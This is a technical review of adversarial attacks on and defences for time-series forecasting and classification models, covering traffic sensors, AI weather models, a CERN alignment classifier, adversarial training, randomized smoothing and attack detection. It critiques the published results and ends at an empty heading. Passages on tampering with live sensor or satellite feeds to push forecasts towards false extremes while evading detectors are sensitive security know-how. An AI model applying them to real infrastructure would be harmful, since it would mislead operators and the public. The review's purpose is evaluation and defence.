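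In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters on six datasets with four kinds of input fault. These were a brief shock with distorted timing, a break in the usual relation between channels, a switch to a new pattern with readings missing around the switch, and a sensor failure that spreads to other channels. They placed each fault in a part of the input window that matters for the forecast.

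Shocks and broken relations raised the median error by no more than 18 per cent for any model. The switch to a new pattern raised it by 9 per cent for an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and by about 87,000 per cent for TimesFM. Spreading sensor failures raised it by between 8 and about 10,000 per cent. Across all 21 models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to rank lower on robustness (rank correlation of −0.544).

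The enormous percentages need careful interpretation because the input changes were far larger than any that would count as small in an attack study. A naive forecaster that repeats the last reading got worse by 27,400 per cent under the pattern switch, which can happen only if the fault moved that reading a very long way. Zhao and colleagues also score every forecast against the original future, without the switch, so a model that sensibly follows the new pattern counts as wrong. The LSTM does well partly because it barely responds to the change, and its error on clean data was about 40 per cent higher than TimesFM's.

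Results from attack tests do not predict results from fault tests. At worst, SimBA roughly doubled the error of Chronos, while the faults multiplied it by more than 500 on average. UniTS was among the more accurate models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and also held up best against SimBA, so greater accuracy does not always mean less robustness. The traffic office would need to run both kinds of test on its own forecaster, with an attack budget in vehicles and faults taken from its maintenance records.

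## Testing within the limits a real attacker faces

Most published attacks on forecasters treat each input window as a separate problem. Someone tampering with a live feed has less freedom, because they can send only one value for each moment, must send it before later values arrive, and must avoid values that would look wrong to whoever checks the feed. A test that ignores these limits usually makes a forecaster look weaker than it is. It can also make the forecaster look stronger, because the search may focus on impossible changes and miss possible ones.

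### One reading in two windows

Take again the forecaster that predicts the last value plus the last change, and suppose the readings are 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16. The first window holds 10, 12, 13 and 15, and the second holds 12, 13, 15 and 16. Both give a forecast of 17. An attacker who wants high forecasts may move any reading by up to 0.5, and the best choices are these:

| | Reading of 13 | Reading of 15 | Reading of 16 | Forecast |
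|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 12.5 | 15.5 | not yet measured | 18.5 |
| Second window | 13 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

Testing the windows separately would show both forecasts rising by 1.5. But the sensor reports the fourth reading only once, so it cannot be both 15.5 and 14.5. If the attacker sends 15.5, the best they can then do in the second window is raise 16 to 16.5, which gives a forecast of 17.5. An attacker who wants every later forecast to be high gains 0.5 each time, a third of the gain found by testing the windows separately.

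How much the restriction weakens an attack depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants large errors, in either direction, can raise one reading and lower the next. The forecasts then alternate between 1.5 above and 1.5 below what they would have been, so having to send a single value does not make this attack any weaker.

### One change for each moment

The attack in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* follows this rule from the start. It assigns one change $p_t$ to each time step $t$, and every window that contains the step receives the same change:

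$$\delta_{n,l}=p_{n+l-1},\qquad |p_t|\le\varepsilon\,|v_t|$$

Here $\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to the $l$-th reading of the window that starts at step $n$, and $v_t$ is the true reading. The tests used $\varepsilon=0.1$, so a count of 200 vehicles could change by up to 20. A count of zero could not change, so this attack could not make an empty road appear to have traffic.

To choose $p_t$, the attack computes the gradient in every window that contains step $t$ and adds the gradients. If raising a reading makes some forecasts worse and others better, the gradients partly cancel, and the reading moves in the direction that does the most harm overall. The attack repeats this ten times, changing the reading slightly each time.

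The researchers tested four forecasters that predict 96 steps from the previous 96. The table shows how much several attacks raised the mean squared error of one of them, TimesNet, on road occupancy data. ADJM is an older attack designed for wind power forecasts.

| Attack | Each window separately | One change per time step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
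| Purpose-built attack | not applicable | 15.5% |

The fall from 59.6 to 2.8 per cent exaggerates the protection that consistency gives. The researchers made the older attacks consistent by picking, for each time step, one change at random from those computed for different windows. This weakens the attacks because it mixes fragments of many separate searches. The 15.5 per cent figure is a better estimate of the damage a consistent attack can do, though a stronger search might do more.

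Results also varied widely between models. The purpose-built attack raised SegRNN's error on the road data by only 4.0 per cent, but iTransformer's error on electricity consumption by 55.6 per cent. A tester therefore can't correct window-by-window results by reducing them all by the same proportion.

This attack still relies on information that a live attacker would not have. In the traffic office's case, the eight o'clock count appears in windows that end as late as 8:55, and the errors in those windows depend on the true traffic up to 9:55. The attack uses all of this to choose how to change the eight o'clock count. It is useful for finding weaknesses on recorded data, but it does not simulate tampering with a live feed.

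### Acting as the data arrive

A live attacker chooses one change at a time, with everything already sent fixed. Write $\tilde x$ for a reading as sent, $w$ for the window length and $r_t$ for the reference forecast. The simplest live attack solves, at each step,

$$\delta_t=\arg\max_{|d|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_{t-w+1},\dots,\tilde x_{t-1},\,x_t+d),\;r_t\big)$$

On the simple forecaster, this rule shifts the first forecast by 1 and every later one by 1.5, so the attacker loses almost nothing. A forecaster that draws on the whole window takes longer to corrupt. Someone who starts tampering with the traffic feed at eight o'clock has altered only one of the window's twelve readings at first, and can't alter all twelve until 8:55. The rule also ignores how the current change will affect later forecasts. An attacker could use the model's own predictions to plan ahead.

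In *INTARG*, the attacker also chooses when to attack. The attacker knows the weights of a small network that forecasts electricity use one step ahead, but sees only a rolling buffer of recent data. With each forecast, the system computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker records recent interval widths and attacks when the current interval is among the widest, for example in the top 10 per cent. The attacker alters the input using FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it, with the change limited to 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the data's range.

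The tests compared INTARG with an attack without selective timing, using minute-by-minute records from one household and from 25 homes around Austin, Texas. Under the 5 per cent limit, with an iterative attack called BIM, the root mean squared error on the single household was 0.280 for INTARG and 0.129 for the comparison. On the Austin homes it was 0.241 and 0.100. These are the largest gaps, and they are the basis for the claim that INTARG raises the error by up to 2.42 times with attacks in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. At the 15 per cent limit, the BIM errors on the single household were much closer, at 0.310 for INTARG and 0.287 for the comparison.

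The ratios compare one attack with another, and the paper gives no figure for the error without an attack. INTARG attacks when the interval is wide, which the paper treats as a sign of high confidence, but the paper also says that intervals widen when demand is volatile. INTARG therefore attacks when the model is least certain and probably wrong anyway. The score counts only those moments, so without a baseline it doesn't show how much of the error the attack caused.

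A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a forecaster's average error is 0.05 on 90% of time steps and 0.20 on the remaining 10%, which are volatile, and that an attack adds 0.05 to the error at any step it targets. The average error on the attacked steps is 0.25 if the attacker targets only the volatile steps, and 0.115 if they target every step. The first figure is about 2.2 times the second, even though choosing the moment did no extra damage. A fair test would also report the error on the same steps without the attack, and run the same attack at random times.

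Scoring only the moments of attack also omits later forecasts that use the same altered readings. If each window holds twelve readings, altering every tenth reading changes every window, so an attack on "10 per cent of time steps" can affect 100 per cent of forecasts. It is unclear whether INTARG keeps its changes in later windows, or whether it leaves the older readings in an attacked window unchanged.

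INTARG was also harder to detect. With FGSM at the 5 per cent limit on the single household, the detector's F1-score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. The F1-score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. According to the paper, the detector still caught many of the attacks but raised more false alarms. An operator who investigates every alarm might therefore find the attacker but waste a lot of work on false alarms.

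### Which changes look plausible

Attack studies use several limits to keep altered data believable. Each one controls a single property, and an attacker can exploit the rest.

| Limit | What it controls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The largest change to any reading | Readings that jitter by the full allowance, or a sensor that disagrees with its neighbours |
| Number of altered steps | How often the attacker acts | One absurd spike |
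| Smoothness | Jumps between neighbouring readings | A slow drift to a false level |
| Statistical features | Summaries such as the mean and spread | The same readings in a different order |
| Dynamic time warping distance | Differences that remain after stretching time | A real pattern at the wrong time |

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares the shapes of two series while allowing for differences in timing. It pairs the readings of one series with those of the other, in order, so that every reading has at least one partner. The first readings must pair with each other, and so must the last. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference that any such pairing can achieve. With $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ readings of $x$ and the first $j$ of $y$, it follows from

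$$D(i,j)=|x_i-y_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

where $D(0,0)=0$ and all other values with a zero index are infinite.

Suppose the true counts are 100, 130, 100 and 100, and the attacker sends 100, 100, 130 and 100. Two readings differ by 30 when the windows are compared position by position. DTW aligns the two surges and gives a distance of zero. The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum are also identical, because the attacker has only changed the order. Yet the simple forecaster predicts 100 from the true window and 70 from the altered one.

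Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for small delays, which makes sense where clocks drift or data arrive late, and a tester can cap how far apart in time two paired readings may be. But forecasters rely heavily on the timing of recent readings, so DTW can be too lenient about changes in timing. It can also be too strict about small changes spread over many readings. On a flat series, adding 5 vehicles to each of twelve readings gives a distance of 60, twice that of a single false spike of 30 vehicles, though the spike is much easier to see.

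Limits on smoothness have a similar weakness. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They altered only the temperature near the ground, one of the model's 20 variables, and in one test only over South America. The attack pulled the 24-hour forecast towards conditions four days later, with a penalty when a weather field's total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring grid points, exceeded a limit. Adding the penalty made the change more diffuse than the visible patch that appeared on the map without it.

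A smooth map can still be physically inconsistent. The attack left wind and surface pressure unchanged, though both are related to temperature. Arif and colleagues treat this as a success because fewer fields look different, but a check of temperature against pressure might detect the mismatch. Restricting the attack to one region also weakened it, and temperatures there did not match the target.

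They report that the South American attack had about a tenth of the overall magnitude of random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. However, the noise covered every variable across the globe, while the attack changed one variable at about 6 per cent of the grid points. At the values it changed, the attack was roughly twice as strong as the noise. A test should therefore report the size of a change where it occurs, because a total over the whole input hides this difference.

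### Noise limits from a particle accelerator

A better limit is based on how the equipment behaves. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) set such a limit in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* for a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber, and each crystal works only within a very narrow range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal and watch two monitors that measure particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. A neural network labels each window of the resulting two-channel series as "channeling" (the crystal is well aligned), "partial well" (a weaker, unwanted effect) or "no channeling".

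The two monitors respond to the same beam, so a fluctuation in the beam affects both. Each also has its own electronic noise. Fink and colleagues therefore build every allowed change from a shared part and a separate part:

$$\delta_{t,c}=\sigma_c\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}}u_t+\varepsilon^{\text{ind}}v_{t,c}\big),\qquad |u_t|\le1,\;|v_{t,c}|\le1$$

Here $c$ is the channel, $\sigma_c$ is its standard deviation in the window, $u_t$ is the shared fluctuation and $v_{t,c}$ is the channel's own noise. They set $\varepsilon^{\text{com}}$ to 0.10 and $\varepsilon^{\text{ind}}$ to 0.02, based on the noise in normal recordings. Either channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two can move apart by only 0.04. A plain size limit of 0.12 would let them move apart by 0.24, a difference the beam would not produce. The traffic office could use the same structure for neighbouring sensors,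 with a shared part for demand and weather and a smaller part for counting errors.

Preprocessing can also make an attack test unrealistic. Before classification, the software rescales each channel of a window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length of 630. Attack software normally alters the numbers that go into the network, after these steps. If it changes one rescaled reading, the mean is usually no longer 0, and no real signal could have produced that input. An attacker also can't change the zeros that the software adds. Fink and colleagues placed the noise model, the rescaling and the padding in front of the network as an extra layer, so PGD searches over raw signals and its gradients pass through the whole pipeline.

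Robust accuracy is the share of the 296 test windows for which the attack found no allowed change that altered the label. Foolbox and ART are standard attack libraries. The last column includes only the attacks that still worked when checked against the real pipeline and its limits.

| Attack | Library | Robust accuracy reported by the attack | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the full pipeline | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
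| Directly on the rescaled window | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |
| Through the full pipeline | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| With the rescaling frozen | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| With the padding open to change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |

The direct attack makes the classifier look almost defenceless, but most of its successes use impossible inputs. In the last two rows, the check removes these invalid attacks, and the classifier then looks safer than it is because much of the search was spent on changes that could not occur. Filtering out invalid inputs after the search is therefore not enough to make the test accurate.

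The 76.7 per cent is unexpectedly lower than the 79.4 per cent from the full-pipeline attack, so either the check accepted some changes outside the noise model or the full-pipeline attack missed some valid ones. The two libraries' results also differ by more than four points on the same test with the same settings, which is another reason to run several attacks and report the worst one.

Operators judge alignment from the trend over many windows and might ignore a single wrong label. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for one consistent change to a recording that would mislead the classifier for as long as possible. On one recording, this change switched the classifier's output from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout windows 190 to 205, with no sudden jumps in the class probabilities. Such an error could make operators miss the correct angle and repeat the scan. This single example,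 computed from a finished recording, shows that persistent errors are possible but not how common they are.

Fink and colleagues then trained the existing network further on inputs that PGD had altered, a form of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose at all three budgets:

| Shared and separate noise limits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
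| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on clean data rose from 93.9 to 94.3 per cent, a difference of one window. The attack still succeeded on more than 40 per cent of windows at the largest budget. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment is still difficult.

### Tiny changes to a global weather map

Some models take in so many values that changes far below normal noise can add up. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model. GenCast starts from two recent states of the atmosphere, and at the resolution they used, each state holds more than 5 million values at 65,160 grid points. If a forecast were a linear function that gave all these values equal weight, an attack would shift it thousands of times further than random noise of the same size.

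GenCast produces each state of its forecast by removing noise from a random starting point in 40 steps, and computing a gradient through all of them takes too much computation. The attack approximates the process with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low level. It draws new random noise in each of 50 rounds so that the change to the input does not depend on a single draw.

Imgrund and colleagues report that an attacker needs to alter less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, comparable to the data from one satellite. In the experiment, the attack spread tiny changes across the whole grid, and the percentage refers to the size of those changes rather than the share of measurements altered. The changes were limited to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual gap between a short-term forecast and the state that weather services later settle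 on. If that standard deviation were 1 °C, the limit would be 0.0025 °C.

They tried to create a false extreme event, two days ahead, in each of 100 large towns and cities. On average, changes of about 0.08 per cent were enough for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent for rain. At the full 0.25 per cent, the forecast temperature rose by 24.6 °C on average and rainfall by 221 mm over twelve hours.

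The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from a forecast of the 2020 storm and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. Detection rates for the altered inputs stayed below 3.1 per cent even under ideal conditions for the defender, but the resulting forecast can still look suspicious. When the attack hid the European heat wave of 2006, it produced a forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question. Imgrund and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

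The comparison with a single satellite is less certain than the effect on GenCast. The attack changes the finished grid directly, but weather services build that grid by combining many sources with a short-term forecast, and a satellite operator controls only one of those sources. A real attacker would have to predict the grid before it exists, then send satellite data that produce the right changes after being combined with everything else.

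### A checklist for reporting an evasion test

Readers can compare two evasion tests only if both reports state what the attacker could see, change and know. The example entries for a test of the traffic office's forecaster are invented.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and measure of harm | Hide the evening rush hour on the bridge; error in vehicles per five minutes |
| Access to the model | Weights known; a second test allows 1,000 queries and no weights |
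| Access to the data | Four ramp sensors; the bridge sensor is out of reach |
| Timing | Only the newest reading can change; no later readings or true future values |
| Consistency | One value per sensor and moment, carried into every later window |
| Size, in original units | At most 5 vehicles per altered reading; counts stay whole and never fall below zero |
| Plausibility | Differences between neighbouring ramps stay within the range of the past 90 days |
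| Preprocessing | Changes go into the raw counts and pass through the office's own scaling |
| Search | PGD from ten random starts, and SimBA; the worse result counts |
| Comparisons | Clean error on the same forecasts, random noise of the same size, and the same attack at random times |
| Forecasts scored | All of them, from the first altered reading until the last one leaves the window |
| Spread of results | Median, worst 5 per cent and longest run of bad forecasts, over 60 days |
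| Effect of the limits | The same test with each window attacked separately |

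## Defending against altered inputs

An operator whose forecaster fails an attack test can train it to withstand small changes, combine its forecasts over noisy copies of the input, look for signs of tampering, or keep switching between models. Testing with attacks developed against the undefended model can make any of these defences seem better than it is. An attacker who knows about the defence will search for new changes that get past it, so a fair test must include the same kind of search.

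### Adversarial training

Ordinary training makes the error small on recorded windows. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst windows an attacker could produce from them:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

One training round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of windows and the futures that followed them.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run an attack such as PGD on each window, to find a harmful change $\delta$ within the budget $S$.
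3. Forecast from the altered windows and measure the error against the true futures.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that error.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack in every round because the weights have changed. With ten PGD steps, a round needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. The training doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst change and the model learns to resist only the kind and size of change used in training.

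Liu, Park and colleagues replaced PGD with a second network that learns to generate harmful changes to a few randomly chosen series. They alternate between training this network to raise the forecaster's error and training the forecaster to predict the true future despite the changes. The operator doesn't know how many series a real attacker will alter, so that number is a setting to tune.

They tested this min-max training on DeepVAR, a probabilistic forecaster, using ten series from each dataset. The scores below are weighted quantile losses, which measure the error of a probabilistic forecast (lower is better). The attack is the version that randomly chooses which series to alter and does not alter the target series.

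| Data and attack | No defence | Training on random noise | Noise training and smoothing | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, all other series open to change | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, three series altered | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity, five series altered | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
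| Electricity, all other series open to change | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

On traffic data, min-max training almost cancelled the effect of the widest attack. On electricity data, it did worse than no defence when the attacker altered three series, but better when the attacker altered five. This is odd because an attacker allowed to alter five series could alter only three. The five-series attack probably failed to find more damaging changes, so the result of 0.527 may overstate how well the defence works.

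In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) added altered input windows, paired with the correct answers, to the training data of two LSTM models, one forecasting a household's electricity use and the other the remaining life of hard disks. They report that this cut the root mean squared error by 72.41 per cent for electricity and 94.81 per cent for hard disks.

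These percentages match what you get by comparing the average error under attack before the defence with the error on *clean* data after it. Using altered data for both errors gives reductions of about 67 and 95 per cent. The hard-disk model's error on clean data also fell by 82 per cent, from 0.0715 to 0.0129, so much of the gain came from better forecasting rather than resistance to attack. Krishan and colleagues trained and tested with the same two attacks, FGSM and BIM, and don't say whether they recomputed them on the retrained model. If they didn't, the results show only that attacks computed on the original model no longer work on the retrained one.

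An attacker facing an adversarially trained model can search for longer, try a different kind of change, or make larger changes than those used in training. The CERN classifier, for example, was still vulnerable after adversarial training.

### Training against an attacker who avoids detection

Adversarial training requires the operator to choose a perturbation budget, which is partly a guess. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead let the attacker make any change that doesn't set off the operator's detector. They assume the attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and its alarm threshold.

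The forecaster, Spacetime, is a state space model, which keeps a hidden state and updates it with each reading. It predicts one client's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84. The detector is a small network that compresses the data to two numbers and reconstructs the data from them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, and its threshold is set to allow four or five false alarms a month. In training, PGD enlarges the change to the input window until another step would trigger the detector. The forecaster then learns to predict the client's actual use from the altered window.

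Anand and Pappas report that this cuts error under attack by up to 10 per cent. That figure compares two forms of adversarial training, using error divided by attack size. The last column below subtracts each model's clean error of about 46 before dividing.

| Limit on the attacker | Size of attack | Mean absolute error under attack | Error per unit of attack | Added error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
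| Detector must stay silent | 634 | 225 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Fixed size limit | 397 | 154 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Dividing the whole error by the attack size favours the model that faced the larger attack, because its clean error (the error it makes on unaltered inputs) is divided by a larger number. Subtracting the clean error first removes the 10 per cent advantage. This correction is approximate, since clean error and added error don't simply sum, but the published ratio is still only weak evidence that training against a detector works better.

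Three other datasets allow a comparison with an undefended model. Training against the detector cut the error under attack by 5 per cent on San Francisco traffic, 16 per cent on river flow and 3 per cent on US births. On river flow, though, the error on unaltered inputs also fell, by 31 per cent, and the attack added more error after training (2.75) than before (1.44). On births, the attack raised the undefended model's error only from 379.1 to 380.3, so the defence had little added error to remove.

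A much simpler attack multiplies all the readings in a window by one well-chosen factor. It raised the births error to 922 without triggering a different detector, which checks the size of the forecast error, while PGD reached only 379.5 under the same detector. The simpler attack needs no gradients, but the attacker has to know the true future to choose the factor. Anand and Pappas report it only for undefended models, so it is unclear whether their training helps against it. Training a forecaster on weak PGD attacks may do little to protect it against strong ones.

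They also analyse why some forecasters amplify changes. If the model is linear, a matrix $H$ turns the window into the forecast, and the worst change of Euclidean length 1 (the square root of the summed squared changes) has an exact effect:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1}\big\|H(x+\delta)-Hx\big\|_2=\sigma_{\max}(H)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(H)$ is the largest singular value of $H$, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. A model that feeds its own predictions back in can make this number grow quickly with the horizon. If each step multiplies an error by 1.1, the error has roughly tripled after twelve steps. An operator can check for such growth before deployment, though the exact formula doesn't hold for a network with nonlinear layers.

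### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing provides a guarantee that adversarial training cannot provide. The operator makes, say, 1,000 copies of the input window, adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading, runs the forecaster on each copy and reports the median forecast.

An attacker who changes the window moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the two sets of forecasts can't differ much. This is true of any forecaster, and the operator doesn't need its weights. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, for one channel at one future step. For any change $\delta$ of Euclidean length up to $r$,

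$$h_{\underline p}(x)\;\le\;h_p(x+\delta)\;\le\;h_{\overline p}(x),\qquad \underline p=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big),\quad \overline p=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac r\sigma\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use this result to protect anomaly detectors, and it applies equally to a forecast.

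If the noise has $\sigma=1$ and the attacker can change the input by a length of up to $r=0.5$, the limits for the median are $\Phi(-0.5)=0.31$ and $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$, because $p=0.5$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$. The smoothed median therefore stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecasts made from noisy copies of the original input.

The forecaster worked out by hand earlier gives an example. It predicts the last value plus the last change, so from the readings 10, 12, 13 and 15 it forecasts 17. Its weights on the last two readings are −1 and 2, so noise with $\sigma=1$ spreads the forecasts around 17 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The 31st and 69th percentiles are about 15.9 and 18.1. The worst change of length 0.5 lowers the third reading by 0.22 and raises the fourth by 0.45, which moves the forecast exactly to the upper limit of 18.1.

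Smoothing gives the operator a known limit on the damage, but it does not make this model safer, because the median of its noisy forecasts is still 17 and responds to changes just as before. With a deep network, smoothing can also remove sharp jumps in the forecast that an attacker would exploit.

The operator can only estimate the percentiles, since the noise is random. To be 99.9 per cent sure of covering the true 69th percentile with 1,000 copies, the operator should take roughly the 737th forecast in ascending order instead of the 692nd. The median is also better than the mean, because forecasts have no upper limit and a few extreme ones can change the mean greatly.

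### When the guarantee is too wide to use

The guarantee depends on the Euclidean length of the whole change, which grows with the number of altered readings. Suppose the traffic office adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 vehicles. An attacker who changes the newest reading from four ramp sensors by 5 vehicles each makes a change of length $\sqrt{4\times5^2}=10$. This is half the standard deviation, so the limits are again the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the attacker keeps this up for an hour, changing all twelve readings from each sensor, the length rises to about 35 and the limits widen to the 4th and 96th percentiles. If the attacker could alter all 3,600 readings in the window equally, the 31st-to-69th range would cover changes of at most a sixth of a vehicle per reading.

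More noise brings the percentiles closer to the median, but it also spreads out the forecasts. In the hand-worked model the two effects cancel, so the limit is 1.1 above or below the forecast at any noise level. In a deep network, heavy noise can hide the pattern the forecaster needs. The guarantee limits only how far an altered input can move the smoothed forecast, which may itself be wrong.

Yoon and colleagues brought smoothing to single-series forecasters in 2022. According to Liu, Park and colleagues, the guarantee in that work holds only as the change shrinks towards zero. Their own covers changes of any size in a forecaster with $d$ series. If $G(q)$ is the probability that the smoothed forecast falls below a level $q$, and $G_\delta(q)$ is the same probability after the attack, then

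$$\sup_q\,\big|G(q)-G_\delta(q)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

With ten series and a change half as long as the noise level, the right-hand side is 1.58. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound gives the operator no information. For the office's 300 sensors, it becomes informative only when the change is shorter than 6 per cent of the noise level.

The factor $\sqrt d$ in the bound is unnecessary. Two Gaussian noise distributions whose centres are half a standard deviation apart overlap by about 80 per cent regardless of the number of series, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most $2\Phi(0.25)-1\approx0.20$. A correct bound can still be much looser than necessary, so an operator should calculate it for a realistic attack before relying on it.

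Liu, Park and colleagues did not directly test their guarantee, because they scaled the noise to each reading, while the guarantee assumes noise of the same size everywhere. They also trained the smoothed model on noisy data. On traffic data, it scored almost the same as the model that had noise training but no smoothing, so most of the benefit there probably came from the training.

Running the forecaster 1,000 times every five minutes takes between three and four runs a second, which is easy for a small network but could require a lot of compute for a large pretrained one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can average gradients over many noisy copies of the input and search for a change that moves the median. If that change is within the certified length, the limits still hold, apart from the small chance that the sampling misjudged them. For longer changes, only an attack test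 can show how well the smoothed model holds up.

### Detecting altered readings

A detector leaves the forecaster as it is and checks whether incoming readings look genuine. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, use TimesFM for this without training it on the system it watches. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading, and the detector compares the predictions with what arrives. With $r_k$ for the list of gaps at step $k$ and $\hat\Sigma$ for their usual sizes and correlations, estimated on clean data, the alarm sounds when

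$$r_k^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,r_k>\tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ sets the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, the traffic office would get between one and two false alarms a day.

TimesFM was tested as a detector on a simulated mass on a spring and a simulated power network with 34 measurements. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back in a loop while the real system does something else. On the spring, a conventional detector with a physical model of the system raised alarms for only three steps. TimesFM raised sustained alarms, but they started 20 steps after the replay did, about the length of the recording. On the power network, TimesFM raised alarms throughout the replay.

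TimesFM also caught attacks that Anand and colleagues had designed to evade the physical-model detector. This result is limited because the simulated attacker didn't know TimesFM was there. The researchers therefore ran a small further test in which the attacker could query both detectors and adjust the attack over 20 rounds. Over ten trials with one sensor, the average error the attacker could cause in the estimated state of the spring fell from 0.637 to 0.007.

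This is encouraging, but Anand and colleagues call it preliminary, and 20 rounds of queries is a weak search. An attacker who has TimesFM's weights could use gradients instead, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD harmed TimesFM far more than any other model. The detector also adds any reading that raises no alarm to the history it forecasts from, so an attacker might shift the readings slowly enough for the predictions to follow.

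After an alarm, the operator still needs an input for the forecaster. In the spring simulation, replacing suspect readings with TimesFM's predictions gave smaller errors than using the altered readings, even when the only sensor was under attack. Over a long attack, however, TimesFM would increasingly base its predictions on its own earlier ones.

Operators might also monitor explanations, which show how much each reading influenced an output, and investigate when an unexpected part of the input window suddenly matters. However, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* shows that an attacker can manipulate a classifier's prediction and its explanation together, so a normal-looking explanation doesn't prove that the input is genuine. The finding is for classifiers, but anyone who monitors a forecaster's explanations should test whether the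 same attack works on it.

### Certified anomaly detection

An attacker can also target the anomaly detector, to hide an anomaly or set off false alarms. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues smooth the detector's anomaly score using 1,000 noisy copies of each window. They then convert the resulting guarantee from Euclidean distance to dynamic time warping (DTW), which allows for small delays.

Converting a Euclidean smoothing guarantee into a DTW guarantee is difficult because a short delay can change many readings while leaving the DTW distance near zero. For each reading, let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between it and any other reading within four steps, and let $R=\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$. If $R$ is at least the Euclidean radius $r$ that smoothing covers, the DTW guarantee is zero. Fast-changing series therefore often get no DTW guarantee. For example, a window of 50 readings that alternates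 between 0 and 0.1 has $R\approx0.71$, so a smoothing guarantee of $r=0.5$ gives a DTW guarantee of zero.

When $r$ exceeds $R$, the published DTW guarantee is

$$e=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M,\qquad M=\max_i\Delta_i$$

This formula appears to overstate the safe distance. It accounts for an attacker who puts all the extra change into one reading, but spreading the change over many readings reduces the safe distance to $r-R$. With $r=1$ in the alternating example, the formula gives 0.61 and the corrected distance is 0.29. An attacker who raises every 0 to just over 0.141 and lowers every 0.1 to just below −0.041 produces a series at a DTW distance of about 0.35. Its Euclidean distance is slightly more than 1, which is outside the range smoothing covers. The detector might still give the right answer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

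The share of certified windows can also be misleading. On a credit-card dataset, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues certified 99.86 per cent of windows for a detector called COUTA, but its F1-score fell from 0.192 to 0.003. A detector that almost always gives the same answer is easy to certify but useless. The method did better on one benchmark series, where a DTW-based attack cut the undefended detector's F1-score from 0.682 to 0.084, while the smoothed detector scored 0.948 under attack. The attack was larger than the average guarantee, so this result is experimental evidence rather than proof.

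### Moving-target defence

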